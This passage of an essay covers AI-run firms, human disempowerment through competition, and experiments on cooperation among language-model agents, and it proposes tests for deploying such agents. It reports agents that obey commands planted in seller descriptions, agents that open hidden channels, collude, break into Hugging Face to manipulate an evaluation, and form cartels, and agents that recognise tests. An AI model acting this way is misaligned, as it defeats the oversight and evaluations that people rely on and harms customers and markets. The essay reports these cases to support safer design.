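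Christiano answered that an AI manager that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants is a central example of misalignment. He also doubted that competition would do much damage to owners who spend money on people. He estimated that if the average owner reinvested 99% of its income, an owner who reinvested 95% would lose about half its share of the world's wealth while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income reinvested, the loss is just under a third.

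Critch also argued that simple goals, such as producing more, are easier to cooperate on than complicated ones, such as preserving human values. The parts of each country that pursue production might therefore work together and crowd out the rest. Christiano asked why they would, since an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese rivals would lose business to them, and one that sold its methods would benefit America. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. That explains why they would trade, but not why their owners would receive none of the gains.

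Carl Shulman, another commenter, expected governments to step in. He thought honest AI advisers would warn leaders that they would die along with everyone else, and that a few powerful states could then force a slowdown. Critch was less sure that rival states would stop loosening their control in time.

By the end, Critch and Christiano agreed that alignment and coordination both matter, but they still disagreed about which would benefit more from additional researchers and how reliable an AI manager has to be before firms will use it. Critch expects firms to accept one that gives them an advantage over rivals, even if it isn't safe for society. Christiano thinks that looking after people would cost firms very little once researchers know how to align an AI system with its owner. His objection is convincing for shareholders but much less so for people who own no shares, because an AI manager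 could serve its shareholders perfectly and do nothing for anyone else.

### Machines that build machines

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, describe another way for the resources to disappear. In their model, machines use electricity to build new machines and to make goods for people. Each machine's software determines how many new machines it builds before it starts making goods, and the machine copies this software onto each new one. The most efficient machine builds exactly one replacement. People can't rewrite the software, but the firm that owns a machine decides how much electricity it gets.

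If buyers know exactly what software each machine runs, the market can keep the harmful types out. Machines that build more than one copy can have a price of zero, so a firm earns nothing from the extra copies. The firm therefore gives such machines less electricity, and they don't spread. If buyers can't tell machines apart at all, every machine sells for the same price and gets the same electricity. A type that builds even slightly more than one copy then multiplies and displaces the efficient machines.

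Even an almost perfect test doesn't prevent this. Suppose buyers see how many copies a machine has built, with a random error of up to 0.1 either way, and the likelihood of an error falls steadily to zero at that limit. An efficient machine never produces a reading above 1.1, and a machine that builds 1.01 copies produces one only 0.5% of the time. Even if buyers scrap all of a machine's copies after such a reading, this type grows by a factor of 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, in each generation and doubles in about 140 generations. Halving the excess over one copy halves the type's advantage but cuts the chance of detection to a quarter, so some excess is small enough to spread however accurate the test is.

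In the only stable equilibrium, the machines make only more machines and people consume nothing. People still own all the firms and electricity, but they earn nothing from them because the firms make no profit and the price of electricity is zero. Hadfield and Koh call this a stark failure of the first welfare theorem, which says that competitive markets reach Pareto-efficient outcomes.

The result depends partly on small deviations almost always going unnoticed. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch the 1.01 machine 5% of the time, and its numbers would shrink by about 4% per generation. With the original errors, inspectors could stop its growth by counting exactly how many copies a random one in 200 machines built and scrapping all of an offender's copies.

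The argument depends most on the assumption that machines pass on their own software to the machines they build. Suppose the law required every new machine to get its software from a master copy that people control. A faulty machine might still build too many machines, but they wouldn't inherit the fault. Inspectors could check that the software matched the master copy without having to understand it. This rule would be harder to apply when one AI system helps to train the next, because the new system is supposed to be different. Inspectors would then have to test whether the new system diverts resources to building more systems like itself.

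*The Selfish Machine* makes a related reply to Dan Hendrycks's argument that competition will favour selfish AI systems. It argues that as long as people choose which systems to keep, they can select for docility and obedience, even in a ruthless market. It agrees with Hendrycks that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be gravely dangerous. Ely and Szentes's model shows that human selection can fail even before AI systems reproduce unsupervised, because people can select only for traits they can observe.

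### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their future even if each AI system did what its user asked. The economy, governments and culture serve people fairly well now, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think a bigger reason is that all three need people to function. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need soldiers and officials, who may refuse orders. In culture, destructive ideologies tend to die out when they ruin the communities that hold them.

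Firms, governments and ideologies depend on people, and AI could remove that dependence. Firms that replace their workers with AI no longer pay them wages, so people have less to spend and the economy produces less for them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, and automated police could stop a protest before it starts. AI systems could spread an ideology no matter how much it harmed people.

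Each loss makes the others more likely. For example, companies that profit from automation can spend some of their profits lobbying against limits on it. In a mild version, people are richer than today but have little say in what the economy is for. In the worst version, AI-run firms outbid people for land and energy, and people can't afford necessities.

The best evidence for the political part of this argument comes from oil states, where governments that live on oil revenue often answer less to their citizens. Norway, however, has remained a democracy with a large oil income, so the need for taxes isn't the only thing that keeps a government responsive. Norway also still needs its citizens' work, and no historical case can test what happens when a government doesn't.

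*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for assuming that technical progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. That assumption needs a defence, because people who lose their wages also stop buying what AI companies sell. Firms in a production web could replace them as customers, but the argument then depends on the web forming before demand falls.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models the idea as a chain of events in which capable AI leads to widespread use, then to lost jobs, and finally to people who can't afford to live. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come late in the chain, by ensuring that people's needs are met. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that if people live on payments from the state, the state gains power over them while needing them less. They propose measuring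 people's loss of influence, for instance by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, but say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

### Is one power safer than many?

If competition drives people out, one response is to let a single power suppress it. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that this would be dangerous. The single power could impose its values permanently, and the prospect of so much power would attract ruthless people. One accident or successful attack could disable the whole system. A single organisation would probably also do less to test its AI systems for deception than many independent groups would. Rivals who saw a takeover coming might strike first. The essay concedes that a world of many powers also has risks, including the spread of dangerous weapons, repeated attempts at takeover and failures to cooperate.

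These are good reasons to fear a single power, but many powers protect people only if some of them push in a different direction. The production web has thousands of firms and no ruler, and the firms all respond to the same pressure. In the comments on the post, Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would give up control of their technology until humanity died out this century, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power. These are one researcher's guesses from 2021, but they show why he didn't regard many powers as safe in themselves.

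A mistake by one of many competing powers is easier to reverse than a mistake by a single ruler. This is a strong reason to keep many powers and try to limit what they compete over. For example, countries could agree on minimum protections for people and let firms compete on everything else.

### Rules for people outside the bargain

Each of the following rules would cut a different link in these stories.

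| Rule | Link it cuts | Who has to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| **Human ownership, with a right to payouts** | Firms put all their profits into more machines | Company registries and courts |
| **Taxes, or a dividend for every resident** | People who lose their wages can't buy anything | Tax authorities, or a public fund |
| **Decisions reserved for people** | Boards stop checking their AI managers to save time | Regulators, and courts that refuse to uphold unapproved deals |
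| **Limits on machine-only trade** | Firms stop needing human customers | Banks, payment networks and regulators |

Ownership alone isn't enough, since people own everything in Ely and Szentes's model and still get nothing. Owners, including the human owners of A-corps, would need a right to a fixed share of the firm's income that the AI manager couldn't reinvest. Christiano's example suggests that a firm paying out a few per cent more than its rivals would fall behind only slowly. Firms would be more likely to move to another country. One that let them register without human owners, or keep all their profits, could attract many of them within a year. Other countries could respond by refusing to recognise the property of ownerless firms, though they would lose those firms' business.

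The same problem arises with taxes. Suppose AI-run firms earn a total of 100 a year and settle wherever tax is lowest. If two countries both charge 15%, each collects 7.5, but one that cuts its rate to 14% collects 14. If the other country then retaliates until neither collects anything, keeping to 15% is worthwhile only for a government with a discount factor of at least 0.46. With ten countries, the minimum is 0.89. A government that expects to lose the next election may value future revenue less than that.

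It would be safer to tax things that can't move, such as land, water and the electricity that data centres use. People in the stories also run short of these. The tax would have to keep its value when money no longer buys much for people, so firms could, for example, be required to pay for electricity partly in food or housing. The zero-consumption outcome in Ely and Szentes's model couldn't last under such a rule, because firms that made only machines would have no food or housing to pay with. The model doesn't show what would replace that outcome.

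A public fund could reduce the danger that Kulveit and colleagues see in state payments by giving each resident shares that the government couldn't cancel. This would protect residents only as far as the courts enforced it. People would also need to establish the fund while they still had the political influence to demand it.

Reserved decisions have to be few, because people can review only a tiny fraction of what an AI manager does. They could include building new plants, buying water rights and changing the AI manager's instructions. As in the precaution game, a large enough fine, reliably enforced, would keep boards meeting with their AI managers. A law would also avoid the antitrust problem boards might face if they made the agreement themselves. But if foreign rivals could skip the meetings and sell in the same market, boards would press the government to drop the rule, so the government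 would have to apply it to everyone who sells there. It would also need to check that the people who approve decisions understand them, because a board has no control if it signs whatever its AI manager submits.

A complete ban on machine-only trade would stop a lot of useful business. For example, an automated mine might sell metal to a parts maker, which supplies a robot maker, which supplies a house builder. Only the builder sells to people, but all four firms help to house them. Regulators could instead limit the share of the firms' combined output that goes into new machines, and require payments to go through banks that keep records. In one version of Critch's story, some countries loosen their rules to attract production-web firms and these countries' economies boom, so stricter countries have to do the same or lose importance. A group of countries could prevent this by closing its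 markets to firms from places without such limits. Closing markets puts pressure on the firms only while they still need human customers, so the countries would have to agree on the limits before a production web could supply itself.

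## Testing the rules on AI agents before relying on them

Most of the rules so far depend on calculating which choice is best for each firm, and an AI manager may not make that choice. Even a small drop in how reliably firms comply can change the outcome for a whole network. In the stag hunt version of the precaution game, for example, a firm should comply only if each of the other four is at least about 88% likely to comply. If that likelihood fell from 90% to 87%, the firm should defect, and so should every other firm that makes the same calculation.

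Hadfield and Koh report that the top model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, did only 33% better than guessing on tests of strategic reasoning. Newer models often reason explicitly about equilibria, but game theory can't predict which one they will play when there are several, so a designer has to find out by experiment.

### Six models and four mechanisms

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four ways of sustaining cooperation among the same language models. They used four social dilemmas:

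- In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its victim 0.
- The public goods game is a small version of the precaution game. Contributing costs a player 1 and gives 0.5 to each of three players.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, both sellers get the lower one, plus 2 for the seller who named it and minus 2 for the other. Each therefore wants to undercut the other until both reach 2.
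- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over more money, and a partner decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told them to maximise their own points and ran each combination three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions.

Under repetition, players kept the same partners, saw the last three rounds, and had an 80% chance of another round. Under reputation, they met new partners each round and saw those partners' recent records. A fuller version of the records also showed what each partner's earlier partners had done.

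For the other two mechanisms, the models wrote the rules themselves. Under one, each player drafted a mediator by specifying what the mediator would do for each possible number of delegators. Under the other, each player drafted a contract by attaching a payment or a charge to each action. The players then voted for every draft they approved of. The draft with the most votes won, and ties were broken at random. The winning contract took effect only if every player signed it, and each player could still refuse to delegate to the winning mediator.

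The table shows how much of the possible gain the players achieved, from 0% if everyone defects to 100% if everyone cooperates.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| **Reputation, fuller records** | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| **Reputation, simple records** | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
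| **Repetition** | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| **Mediator** | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| **Contract** | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, every cooperative move adds the same amount to the total, so these percentages are also cooperation rates. In the trust game, they measure only how often investors handed over the money, because the total is 20 whether the partner keeps it all or splits it evenly with the investor.

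Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of these mechanisms has an equilibrium in which everyone cooperates, so the gap between 23% and 80% comes from how the models played. The public goods column is the best guide for a network like the one in the precaution game, and contracts did far better than anything else in that column.

### Why reputation did worst

In the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, every model except the two Geminis defected or undercut at least half the time. That left them with bad records, and they defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. The models also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record.

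Fuller records lowered the average from 32% to 23%, perhaps because the models handle long histories poorly. The records should have helped, since they let a player distinguish a cheat from a firm that was punishing one. The models also cooperated less when another round was more likely, though they should have cooperated more. With simple records in the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated 54% of the time when the chance of another round was 70%, and only 32% when it was 90%.

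Reputation may still work for AI-run firms despite these results, because the players had to judge each record for themselves, with no published standard for what counts as a breach or how to respond to one. Tewolde and colleagues leave such standards to future work, so a designer who plans to rely on reputation should test a standard first.

Mediators failed mostly because weak players such as GPT-4o and Qwen often didn't delegate. A strict mediator stops cooperating on behalf of everyone who delegated if one player stays out. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best move but still picked a move at random to "stay unpredictable".

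Contracts can divide the gains badly, which the overall averages don't show. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 under contracts, less than the 1 it would have got if nobody had contributed, while Qwen averaged 1.78. The margins of error are wide, so a few lopsided contracts may explain this, but a designer should check each party's payoff as well as the total.

The other weakness appeared when Tewolde and colleagues added a stag hunt, where the payoff for full cooperation is 5. The players averaged 4.96 with simple reputation records but only 4.33 with contracts, which GPT-4o and Qwen handled poorly. Contracts were the worst of the four mechanisms in this game, despite being the best in the dilemmas, though they still did better than no mechanism (3.67).

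The researchers also simulated users gradually switching to the models that earned most. Cooperation almost disappeared without a mechanism, but with repetition, mediators or contracts, the players ended up with at least 99% of the possible gain. This suggests that competition can strengthen cooperation under good rules. However, users could switch only among the same six general-purpose models, none of which was built to exploit the rules.

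### AI agents in a simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, tested AI agents in a setting closer to ordinary trade. Agents acting for up to 100 customers ordered Mexican food or hired contractors from up to 300 businesses, which also used agents. The agents searched, exchanged messages, made offers and paid. When the customers' agents received a list of the top three matches, the best models came close to the ideal outcome.

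AI agents buying on behalf of customers did worse with more choice. When ordinary search results grew from 3 to 100, the customers' gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Every model also accepted the first offer it received 60–100% of the time. A business could therefore gain more by answering quickly than by cutting its price or improving its service. Rules that depend on buyers comparing sellers, including most reputation systems, would have little effect on such agents.

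Some businesses listed false awards in their descriptions or inserted text posing as instructions to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, but GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to the business that had planted the instructions. Auction theory treats a firm's report as information, but a language model may also follow it as an instruction. A rule that makes honesty a firm's best policy can therefore fail if an AI system reads the reports and a firm writes commands into them.

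The agents in this market didn't learn from earlier rounds, whereas real competitors would. Trivedi and colleagues imagine a Friday evening when booking agents reserve tables they may not use. The restaurants' agents respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people can't get a meal even though there are empty tables. Each system does well by its own measure, so testing any one of them against fixed opponents would miss the problem.

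### Why the experiments disagree

Experiments with repeated games have found very different levels of cooperation in language models. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had three early OpenAI models play 144 kinds of two-player game for ten rounds each. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again after the other player defected once, even if that player cooperated from then on. But *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 more cooperative than people had been in earlier research.

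The prompt explains some of this. GPT-4 began cooperating again in the third round when Akata and colleagues told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes. The model and the game were the same, so the added sentence must have caused the change.

Cooperation also depends on the model and the game. In *CoopEval*, without a mechanism to support cooperation, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, while the newer models almost always defected given the same prompts. Repeating the prisoner's dilemma raised cooperation among the same six models from 10% to 77%. Akata and colleagues also told their players when the game would end, which makes constant defection the equilibrium, whereas the players in *CoopEval* never knew which round would be the last.

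The difference between GPT-4 and the nicer models is harder to explain, because the studies used different models, prompts and lengths of play. *Nicer Than Humans* criticises earlier work, including that of Akata and colleagues, for using short games and for not checking that the models understood the rules, since a misunderstanding can easily look like a preference.

None of this shows how AI agents would behave in a market they share with people. The players in *CoopEval* were all AI agents, and Bansal and colleagues list mixed markets as future work. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) provides some indirect evidence from a prisoner's dilemma tournament that pitted language models against 240 classical strategies. The models did at least as well as the best of these strategies, but adapted less well than people when conditions changed. In a mixed network,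 people might therefore learn to exploit AI managers faster than the managers learned to respond.

### A test procedure

A designer could test the five-firm contract, with its charge of 2.5 for skipping the precaution, in six steps.

| Test | What the designer does | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | Runs the game without the contract | The agents comply anyway |
| **Exploiter** | Trains or tells one agent to beat the rules | It averages more than 2 a month |
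| **Mixed population** | Fills the five places with different models and with people | Compliance collapses in some mixes |
| **Copies** | Lets one owner join under several names | The owner earns more by doing so |
| **Noise and delay** | Makes 2% of precautions fail and inspectors report three months late | One failure ends cooperation |
| **Change of model** | Updates one firm's model, then all five | Any earlier result changes |

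If the agents comply without the contract, the test can't show that the contract works. The agents may just be agreeable, as GPT-4o partly was, and an update could make them less so. The designer should then test the contract on agents that defect without it.

Telling an agent to exploit the rules may not be enough, because some models refuse to try dishonest tactics. The designer can test the rules harder by training the agent for thousands of rounds and rewarding it for everything it earns above 2, the payoff for honest compliance. If the agent learns to switch off the precaution after each inspection, the designer has found a gap in the rules before a competitor does.

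Six models can fill five places in 252 different mixes, so running each mix a few times and then repeating only the worst ones is cheaper than running every mix many times. Experiments with people cost much more, so a designer can save them for the mixes in which AI agents did badly.

The test with copies would expose a flaw in this contract. The other members share each charge equally, so an owner can recover some of its own money through shell companies that have nothing to protect. If two of the six other members are shells, they receive a third of the 2.5 charge, so a default costs the owner only about 1.67 and gains it 2. This is another reason to pay the charges to somebody outside the network.

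Noise matters because agents can respond to it in extreme ways. Five managers as unforgiving as GPT-4 was would stop cooperating for good after the first accident. If that happens in the test, the designer can tell the agents that accidents occur and run the test again. If the added wording keeps them cooperating, it has to become part of the rules, since an owner might otherwise leave it out.

### What a clean result proves

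If the agents take the precaution in all 300 independent trials, the result rules out only breach rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. Agents with a true breach rate of 1% would still complete all 300 trials without a breach about 5% of the time. Five firms that each make one such decision a day make 1,825 a year, so a 1% rate would mean about 18 breaches a year. Ruling out rates above 0.1% at the same confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a breach.

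The trials also have to be independent, and copies of one model are not. If the 300 trials consist of 30 copies in each of ten situations, and copies facing the same situation always act alike, the designer has really run only ten trials. Ten clean trials can't rule out a breach rate of 26%. Varying the situations helps, but one model's results provide little evidence about another model, however many trials it passes. *CoopEval* ran each combination only three times. Even three clean runs can't rule out a breach rate of 63%, so Tewolde and colleagues base their conclusions on totals across many combinations.

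Random trials also underestimate what a determined cheat can do. If a gap in the rules appears in one situation out of a thousand, 300 random trials have a 74% chance of missing it. An agent that can search 10,000 situations will almost certainly find it, and can then use it every time. The exploiter test is therefore more informative than a long run of ordinary trials.

### Agents that recognise a test

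Relying on any of these figures means assuming that agents behave the same way in tests as in real use, but agents can often tell that a situation is artificial. *CoopEval* gave the actions neutral labels and left out the names of the games, yet in one answer printed in the paper, Gemini 3 Flash called its task "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma". A model trained on descriptions of the game may be repeating a textbook answer that it wouldn't apply to a security update.

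Agents may also try to influence the test. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes a cybersecurity evaluation that OpenAI ran in July 2026 on about 1,200 agents, each of which was meant to work alone. The agents found an unauthorised way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organised efforts to manipulate the evaluation. About 700 helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn how the evaluation system worked.

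The incident shows that agents can treat a test as important enough to attack. Recognizing a test could make them behave better or worse than they would outside one, and the incident doesn't show which. The AI sellers that formed cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, for example, recognized that they were in a simulation and might have been more careful with real customers.

A designer can at least calculate how much it would matter if an agent recognised tests. If it recognises nine in ten and always complies when it does, only one test in ten measures its real behaviour. The 1% upper limit on the breach rate from 300 clean trials then becomes 10%. To reduce this error, the designer can build tests from real business records and mix them with live work so that the agent can't tell which is which. The designer can also secretly inspect live decisions. If the breach rate is much higher there than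 in the tests, the test results are unreliable, however many trials they include.

The evaluation also needs protection. The agents shouldn't be able to reach the scoring system, and they should only be able to exchange messages through channels the designer can read. Somebody should try to get around these restrictions before the trials begin.

### Comparing the same agents under different rules

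Törnberg, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, proposes using such tests to build an experimental science of institutions. Researchers would give different rules to populations of AI agents that have the same models, tasks and resources. Social scientists can rarely make such matched comparisons, because countries and companies with different rules also have different people and histories.

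Törnberg recommends repeated trials that vary several rules at once, since one rule may undermine another. In the precaution game, a designer could test every combination of a contract, a mediator and public records, from none to all three, which takes eight populations. Testing one rule at a time would miss a contract that works well alone but fails alongside public records, which could happen if firms made false accusations both to collect the charge and to damage a rival's reputation.

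The proposal uses one score for what the population achieves and another for whether it stays within its purposes and limits, including whether it resists unauthorised coordination. A network of firms could score very well on the first measure by fixing prices. Törnberg adds that experiments can check whether agents follow the objectives people set, but not whether those objectives are legitimate.

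His main example is science. He has built MoltJournal, a journal for AI research agents, with machine-readable rules and a public log of decisions. One proposed rule would require those who run the agents to earn the right to submit papers by having their agents review others' work. An experiment could compare this with voluntary reviewing, using papers that contain known errors to test the quality of the reviews.

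The proposal has no results yet, and Törnberg runs the journal it uses as an illustration. Matching can show that a contract caused one population of agents to cooperate more than another, but firms will later replace those agents, and people will look for ways around the contract. The comparisons would be more useful if some agents kept learning during the trials and researchers repeated the trials with new models.

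### When to halt a deployment

A designer should decide what would stop a deployment before seeing any results, because the designer may be tempted to explain away a failure once firms have spent money on the system. If a trained exploiter repeatedly earns more than 2 in the precaution game, the network shouldn't launch until the designer has closed the loophole and rerun all the tests. The same applies if the rules make customers or other outsiders worse off.

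A deployment should stop the first time agents open a hidden channel, alter records or interfere with the scoring. Even if this happens rarely, the designer can no longer trust the other results.

After launch, the network can set numerical limits. If tests suggested a breach rate of at most 1%, the network should suspend the agents involved if there are ten or more breaches in the first 500 live decisions, since the chance of that many at a 1% rate is only about 3%. It should also plant breaches to check its inspectors. If they find only 4 of 40, a deposit of 8 is too small to deter cheating and would have to rise to 20. If a firm can't pay the difference, its AI managers should lose access until inspections improve. An agent whose model changes should also lose access until the new model passes the same tests.

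If the network halts its agents, the precaution must continue, or the members will be unprotected. The designer should arrange in advance for people or a short, fixed program to keep the precaution running, and test that handover as well.
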